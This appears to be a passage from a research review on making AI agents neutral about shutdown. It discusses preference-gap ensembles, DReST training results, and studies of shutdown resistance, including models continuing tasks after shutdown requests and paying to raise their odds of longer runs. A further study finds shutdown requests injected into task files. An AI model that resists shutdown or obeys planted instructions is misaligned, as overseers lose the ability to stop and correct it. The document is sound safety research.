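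One could build such gaps by designing one member to always rank longer runs above shorter ones, and another to always rank shorter runs above longer ones, with both considering quality only when the lengths are equal. The two agree about quality at any given length and disagree about every pair of different lengths, however large the bonus, so together they satisfy POST exactly. But the first member would give up any amount of quality for a better chance of a long run. The agent is still not neutral, because the ensemble doesn't rank resisting against leaving the button alone. Wider gaps fix the second weakness but don't satisfy the costly-shifts condition.

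### Priority and deference instead of gaps

Ordinary numbers can't represent the ranking of a member that puts length before quality, because no amount of quality adds up to one step of length. Ordinary numbers are Archimedean, which means that any positive amount, added to itself enough times, exceeds any other amount. Benavoli and colleagues give up this property to solve the shutdown problem, but they do so to fill the preference gap rather than keep it open.

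If a person's preference about shutdown doesn't depend on the task, and her preferences about the task don't depend on shutdown, her utility is the sum of a shutdown part and a task part. A sufficiently valuable task can then outweigh the shutdown part. One construction starts from such a person and makes the shutdown part depend on her instruction, so that she prefers the agent to be off if she says "shut down" and on if she says "don't shut down". It also ranks obedience first and lets the task decide only between equally obedient options, which makes evasion impermissible however valuable the task is.

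After a request to shut down, the worked example would look like this, with obedience as the first number in each pair and L's score as the second:

| | No bonus | Bonus of 1,000 on the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Continue | (0, 10) | (0, 1,010) |

Shutting down is the better option in both columns. This solves the problem of bounded disagreement and settles the case that ranking by length left open, where someone has already pressed the button. Benavoli and colleagues note that the idea is simple but hard to learn from preference data, because a finite set of comparisons contains only finite trade-offs.

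An agent that puts obeying instructions first can still prefer to receive some instructions over others. It gets (1, 10) if someone tells it to continue and (1, 0) if someone tells it to shut down, so it has a reason to influence what people tell it. A further rule would have to cover that. Absolute priority is also awkward under uncertainty, because it implies that the agent should give up any amount of useful work to make a misheard instruction slightly less likely.

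Thorstad argues that an agent might respond to a request without any such priority, because the request is evidence. Someone who urgently asks an agent to stop probably knows of a danger, so an agent that cares about the outcome should lower its estimate of what a longer run is worth. In the worked example, if a request lowers L's score for the long run from 10 to 2, resisting changes L's average by 0.4 × 2 − 1 = −0.2, and both members oppose it. But if L is a reward model trained on data without shutdown requests, it may still give the long run 10. A developer can check by having L score the same run with and without a request in the record.

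Disagreement can also be a reason to let a person decide. Benavoli and colleagues study games in which an agent tries to serve a person whose utility it has to learn. They prove that if the person is imperfectly rational, the agent stays under her supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what she wants. An ensemble can represent that uncertainty. If L and S are two equally likely guesses about her utility, always continuing is worth 5 on average and always stopping is worth 2. If she knows which guess is right, leaving the choice to her is worth 7, because she picks the long run when L is right and the short run when S is right. If she chooses wrongly with probability $e$, leaving the choice to her is worth $7(1 - e)$, which is more than 5 when $e$ is below about 29%.

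## Evidence from agents trained to be neutral about shutdown

Nobody has published a test of how a policy trained on a unanimous ensemble treats shutdown. The nearest evidence comes from agents trained with a single reward for choosing at random between trajectory-lengths. These agents lack a preference because of how their developers designed the reward, not because ensemble members disagree. Even so, their behaviour shows whether a trained policy can learn something like a preference gap about shutdown, and how hard it is to tell that gap from status-quo bias.

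### A reward that pays less for repetition

Thornley and colleagues call their reward DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent moves around a small grid collecting coins, and can step on a button that delays its shutdown. It plays the same grid many times in a row. For a coin of value $c$ in the $i$-th run, the reward is

$$\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\left(\frac{c}{m}\right)$$

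where $a$ is the number of earlier runs of the same length, $k$ is the number of lengths available, $m$ is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, and $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1.

Because of the division by $m$, the best possible run pays the same at every length, so a long run has no built-in advantage. The power of $\lambda$ then makes a length pay less if the agent has chosen it too often. With two lengths and $\lambda = 0.9$, these are the multipliers in the fifth run:

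| Earlier runs | Multiplier for a long run | Multiplier for a short run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 long, 2 short | 1 | 1 |
| 3 long, 1 short | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 4 long, 0 short | 0.81 | 1.23 |

The agent can't remember its earlier runs or tell one run from another, so it can't simply alternate. Suppose it plays twice, picks the long run with probability $p$, and always collects as much as it can. Its expected total reward is

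$$1 + \left[p^2 + (1-p)^2\right]\lambda^{1/2} + 2p(1-p)\,\lambda^{-1/2}$$

With $\lambda = 0.9$, this comes to 1.949 if the agent always picks the same length and a maximum of 2.001 if it picks each length half the time. Thornley and colleagues prove more generally that, over any series of two or more runs, a policy that maximises the reward splits its choices evenly between the lengths and collects as much as possible at each one.

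They measure the two halves of this behaviour separately and write the names of the scores in capitals. NEUTRALITY is the entropy, in bits, of the agent's distribution over trajectory-lengths:

$$-\sum_l \Pr(l)\,\log_2 \Pr(l)$$

With two lengths, an even split scores 1, an 80/20 split 0.72, an 89/11 split 0.5, and an agent that always picks the same length scores 0. USEFULNESS is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, where "available" depends on the length it chose:

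$$\sum_l \Pr(l)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}(C \mid l)}{\max \mathbb{E}(C \mid l)}$$

Here $C$ is the value of the coins collected, with a small discount for delay. An agent that collects half the value it could have collected in its run scores 0.5, however long the run was.

In the main example, a run lasts four moves, or eight if the agent presses the button, and the grid holds coins worth 1, 2 and 3. Thornley and colleagues trained ten agents with DReST and ten "default agents" whose reward was just the value of the coins. Each agent played 131,072 runs.

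| | Default agents | DReST agents |
|---|---|---|
| NEUTRALITY | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| USEFULNESS | 0.94 | 0.90 |

The default agents nearly always pressed the button and took the coin worth 3. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time. They took the coin worth 3 when they pressed it and the coin worth 2 when they didn't. They learned to collect coins about as quickly as the default agents, because they learned about both the coins and the lengths from every run.

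### Unequal coins as a sweetening curve

These agents never faced a real sweetening, because dividing by $m$ cancels any advantage of one length over another. In a further experiment, Thornley and colleagues dropped the division. One coin was worth 1 and the other was worth $x$, which they varied from 0.01 to 100, with ten new agents for each value. NEUTRALITY stayed above 0.5 for every $x$ from 0.1 to 10. An agent that always chose the larger coin would score zero unless the coins were equal. A bonus that would break a tie under indifference therefore did not produce a firm preference here.

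We can read these results as a rough sweetening curve. A score of 0.5 allows an 89/11 split, so the agents' choices may have shifted a good deal across the range, whereas agents that settled a preference gap by coin flip would choose each option at the same rate throughout. Because each point comes from different agents, the curve shows how large a bonus the training can offset, not how a single trained agent responds when an option improves.

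The developer also controls how wide the range is. Thornley and colleagues note that lowering $\lambda$ would widen it. With $\lambda = 0.9$, a coin ten times as valuable loses its advantage once the agent has chosen its length about 22 more times than the other length. With $\lambda = 0.8$, it takes only about ten more. In an ensemble, the width of a gap depends on how far the members disagree, which is much harder to adjust.

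A language-model experiment comes closer to a proper sweetening test, because a single model faced many different bonuses. In an earlier version of *Towards shutdownable agents*, Cullen and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on written descriptions of the coin grids. They then tested it on 1,000 new descriptions in which the long run's best coin was worth between 1 and 25 more than the short run's. The model picked the short run 564 times and the long run 436 times. Its average NEUTRALITY was 0.97, so it must have stayed close to an even split on most descriptions. It never picked a long run with the smaller coin, although that option was always available. A model trained on the plain value of the coins took the long run with the larger coin every time.

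One model was sensitive to the coins when trajectory lengths were equal and largely insensitive to them when the lengths differed, as we should expect from a preference gap. But DReST rewards this pattern, so an agent may produce it only to maximise its total reward.

### New grids and new tasks

The later version of *Towards shutdownable agents* tests whether the behaviour carries over to situations the agents never saw in training. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 grids using two standard reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and A2C. They then tested the networks on 200 other grids, none of which was a rotated or reflected copy of a training grid.

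They also trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 prompts about everyday work. In one prompt, the model has to write a policy memo that will be scored out of 10. A run of the default length can produce a memo scoring 7 or 6, and a longer run, which the model has to request, can produce one scoring 10 or 8. The model picks one of these four outcomes. DReST rewards it for choosing the 7 and the 10 equally often and never the others. The 500 test prompts covered different kinds of task.

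| Agent | NEUTRALITY, comparison | NEUTRALITY, DReST | USEFULNESS, comparison | USEFULNESS, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| A2C | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Qwen | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

(The comparison is a default agent for PPO and A2C, and the same model before DReST training for Qwen and Llama.)

Cullen and colleagues were surprised to find that the DReST agents collected a larger share of the available coins than the default agents on new grids, although the default agents did better on the training grids. They suggest that random choices kept the DReST agents from memorising the training grids. However, the grid agents' NEUTRALITY is well short of 1. A score of 0.75 corresponds to a split of about 79/21, so these agents may still lean towards one length on many grids.

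Cullen and colleagues suggest that AI companies could use DReST in their existing training environments by giving the agent an obvious way to change how long it runs, such as asking for more time. Thornley has suggested that a lack of preference between run lengths may be easier to instil than good goals, because anyone can observe how long a run lasted and so reward the agent accurately. Cullen and colleagues plan to test this. If Thornley is right, DReST has an advantage over an ensemble, whose preference gaps depend on reward models that may share the same errors.

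### Paying to influence shutdown

An agent that chooses evenly between lengths may still pay for a better chance of a longer run. Cullen and colleagues tested this with 500 further prompts, although training had only ever offered Qwen and Llama runs of a fixed length. In one prompt, the model is drafting a speech for a mayor and can take an action that makes a longer run more likely but leaves less time for the speech:

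| | Chance of a short run | Score if short | Chance of a long run | Score if long | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the odds alone | 60% | 4 | 40% | 9 | 6.0 |
| Influence shutdown | 30% | 3 | 70% | 8 | 6.5 |

Every prompt in this test has the same structure. Influencing shutdown raises the average score but lowers the score at each length, so an agent that maximises the average influences shutdown and a neutral agent doesn't. Cullen and colleagues read the probability of each answer directly from the model, and repeated the DReST training five times:

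| | Mean probability of influencing shutdown | Prompts where influencing is the likelier answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 0.62 | 59% |
| Qwen after DReST | 0.30 | 1% |
| Llama before training | 0.42 | 53% |
| Llama after DReST | 0.23 | 0% |

If training had only made the models more random, their probabilities would have moved towards 0.5. Instead, Qwen's fell past 0.5, and Llama's started below 0.5 and fell further. In an older test, Llama-3.2-3B could influence a human overseer to get a longer run. DReST training cut the rate at which it did so from 91% to 47%, which is close to the 50% expected from random choice, so that test could not rule out greater randomness as the explanation.

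How neutral the trained models look also depends on the temperature. At temperature 0, they would almost never pay to influence shutdown. At temperature 1, Qwen would pay about 30% of the time, though strict neutrality allows no payment.

Two features of the test leave room for explanations other than neutrality. First, the action always makes a longer run more likely, so a model that had learned to prefer short runs would also refuse it. A test for that preference would let the model give something up to make earlier shutdown more likely. Second, the odds stay the same if the model does nothing, and the prompt describes them as the current state. During training, the short run was also labelled "default", and DReST taught both models to choose it more often. Qwen went from requesting the longer run 99.5% of the time to 49%. A model that had learned to favour whatever the prompt calls the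 default would therefore score well on this test without being neutral.

### Three controls for inertia

Cullen and colleagues ran three controls, each with 200 prompts, that help with the second problem. We can illustrate them by changing the speech's scores for when the model influences shutdown. When it doesn't, the scores are still 4 and 9, with an average of 6.0.

| Test | Scores if it influences (short, long) | Average | Maximises the average | Neutral | Always keeps the default |
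|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| main test | 3, 8 | 6.5 | influences | refuses | refuses |
| better at every length | 5, 10 | 8.5 | influences | influences | refuses |
| no cost | 4, 9 | 7.5 | influences | either | refuses |
| worse on average too | 1, 6 | 4.5 | refuses | refuses | refuses |

The main test can distinguish a neutral agent from one that maximises the average, but not from one that stays with its default whatever the alternative. The control in which influencing is better at every length can make that second distinction. If the agent refuses to influence there, a preference gap can't be the reason, because influencing is better by every standard the agent is supposed to have. Improving the option that the policy already has serves the same purpose in the sweetening test.

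After DReST training, Qwen's choices matched the neutral column. It favoured influencing shutdown when that gave a better score at every length, leaned against it when that gave a worse score at every length, and split almost evenly when the score at each length was the same either way. In that last case, the two options differ only in the odds of each length, so a neutral agent has no preference between them. A neutral agent with inertia would keep the default, but Qwen chose almost at random. Of all the agents in the published tests, Qwen comes closest to having a preference gap about shutdown without inertia.

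Llama behaved like Qwen in the main test and when influencing shutdown was worse on average. But it was reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so carried no penalty, and even when doing so was better at every length. Cullen and colleagues call this overgeneralisation. It looks like inertia. Someone who saw only the main test would have called Llama the more neutral of the two, because it was less likely to accept a loss to influence shutdown.

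Llama's reluctance could be an attachment to the default or an aversion to anything that changes the odds of shutdown. The prompts can't separate these because leaving the odds alone is always the default. A developer could separate them by telling the model that a process delaying its shutdown is already running, and that stopping it would restore the original odds and improve the speech. A model that avoids influencing shutdown should stop the process, while one that keeps its default should leave it running. A model that keeps its default could be dangerous in deployment, because it would resist shutdown whenever resistance was already under way.

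Part of the reluctance may also predate DReST. Before training, Llama's probability of influencing shutdown was 0.42, compared with 0.62 for Qwen. Running the same controls on the untrained models would show how much DReST added. It would also help to vary the size of the improvement. If Llama accepted a gain of 5 points at each length but refused a gain of 1, its behaviour would be better explained by a reluctance to switch that larger gains can overcome than by a fixed rule against changing the odds.

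### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that agents trained this way give up too much performance. In one of his examples, an agent collects coins on a grid. A run lasts two moves, or five if the agent presses a button, and the agent can collect both coins only in the longer run. Ordinary agents learn to press the button. A DReST agent presses it only half the time, and would do the same if the longer run offered a thousand coins. Its USEFULNESS score stays perfect because the score compares each run only with others of the same length. Thorstad concludes that the loss in performance has no upper limit.

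That is true of the number of coins, but not of the share lost. With two lengths and an even split, an agent loses at most half of what it could have collected. The share lost can grow with more lengths, since an agent that chooses evenly among ten might pick the only valuable one just a tenth of the time.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that USEFULNESS is not what people ordinarily mean by usefulness, but they defend using it. An agent that scored well on total coins would have to prefer longer runs, they argue, and agents with such preferences are liable to resist shutdown. They also rely on Thornley's arguments that, in deployment, neutral agents won't choose run lengths at random and can still plan well.

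This answers the complaint about random choices but not the one about lost gains. In the speech example, a neutral agent averages 6.0 when it could have averaged 6.5. If the score for a long run were 90 instead of 9, and influencing shutdown still took away one point, it would average 38.4 when it could have averaged 63.2. So Thorstad is right that neutrality can lose a lot when more time is very valuable and the agent could get it by giving up little. But the shutdown problem is about agents that get themselves more time whenever that looks worthwhile, and the people in charge can still decide to let a neutral agent run for longer. Nobody has measured how much neutral agents lose on realistic tasks, and Cullen and colleagues leave that to future work.

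Whether the price is worth paying also depends, as Thorstad points out, on how much AI systems resist shutdown without such training, and why.

### Preference or momentum?

A model that carries on after someone asks it to stop may prefer to keep running. It may also just be finishing its current task because it continues by default.

Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned each model that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

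An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate of shutdown resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when the instruction added that it should allow shutdown even if this interrupted its task, and 2% when the instruction put shutdown above everything else. Thorstad finds the original result unsurprising, since the models had a task to complete and no reason to think shutdown would do anything except interrupt it.

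In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) followed up this work at Google DeepMind. When they made it explicit that shutdown took priority over the task, resistance disappeared, including in more than 500 trials each with o3 and o4-mini. The model still complied every time when they said it would be wiped and replaced. It also complied when they removed the conflict between the task and the shutdown.

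A strong preference for staying on should have persisted under the clearer wording and appeared when the model was threatened with replacement. A tendency to keep working on a task already started explains the results more simply, but they don't rule out a weak preference for staying on. A model that mostly follows instructions could have one and override it whenever the instructions are clear.

Cullen and colleagues' results from untrained models don't settle this either. Before DReST, Qwen's probability of paying for better odds of a long run was 0.62, but long runs also earned higher scores, and the scores alone may explain this. A developer could test whether a model prefers longer runs for their own sake by giving both lengths the same score, so that the model has no task-related reason to pay for a longer run.

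### Shutdown requests in the middle of real tasks

Clear instructions don't always work with more recent models. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a shutdown request partway through recorded agent sessions and observed what seven models did next. The sessions came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of developers' real conversations with coding agents. The requests took six forms, including a plain "stop now", a cancelled task and a budget warning. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator.

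The table gives the percentage of responses in which the model did not comply. The last column comes from a separate set of runs in which the model could not check who had sent the request.

| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench, no signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 47.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 29.1 |
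| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 3.7 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0 | 23.0 |

When the models had a signature to check, they failed to comply in 0.8% of responses on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Most models failed far more often without one. In 77% of these extra failures, across both benchmarks, the model carried on with the task without refusing or asking for a delay.

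Some of this noncompliance is reasonable caution about forged requests. When Biyani and colleagues hid a shutdown request inside files the agent read for its task, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly stopped in 26 of 32 cases, while Fable 5 stopped in one and Qwen in none. But caution can't explain every case, because on SWE-chat, 61% of the responses that didn't comply came after the model had checked the signature and learned that it was genuine.

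A separate AI model sorted the reasons that the models gave for not complying:

| Stated reason (% of non-compliant responses) | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| puts the task first | 12 | 22 | 26 |
| has nearly finished | 14 | 5 | 8 |
| treats the request as a deadline | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| suspects the request | 8 | 39 | 21 |
| agrees to stop but picks "postpone" | 2 | 0 | 19 |
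| other | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| none given | 52 | 24 | 9 |

The first three rows all concern the task and together account for 28% to 35% of cases in each set. In response to the budget warning, one model hurried to apply its fix before the budget ran out. No row covers wanting to keep running for its own sake, though that reason could be among the "other" responses or behind the many with no stated reason. Biyani and colleagues caution that a stated reason doesn't establish a model's underlying motivation.

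The rates give some independent support for momentum. When the models could check a signature, they complied most reliably if the request said that the task had been cancelled, which left them nothing to finish. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start of a session to 1.2% near the end, and more of the models wrote that they had nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench, however, Qwen's rate fell from 21.6% near the start to 2.9% near the end, mostly because it called fewer requests suspicious.

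These tests measure whether a model obeys a request it has already received, which neutrality alone does not guarantee. They also always interrupt a task in progress, so continuing is the default. A developer could reverse this by having the session end after the request unless the model asks to continue. A model that kept running only because that was the default should then let the session end more often, while one that prefers to keep running should ask for more time.
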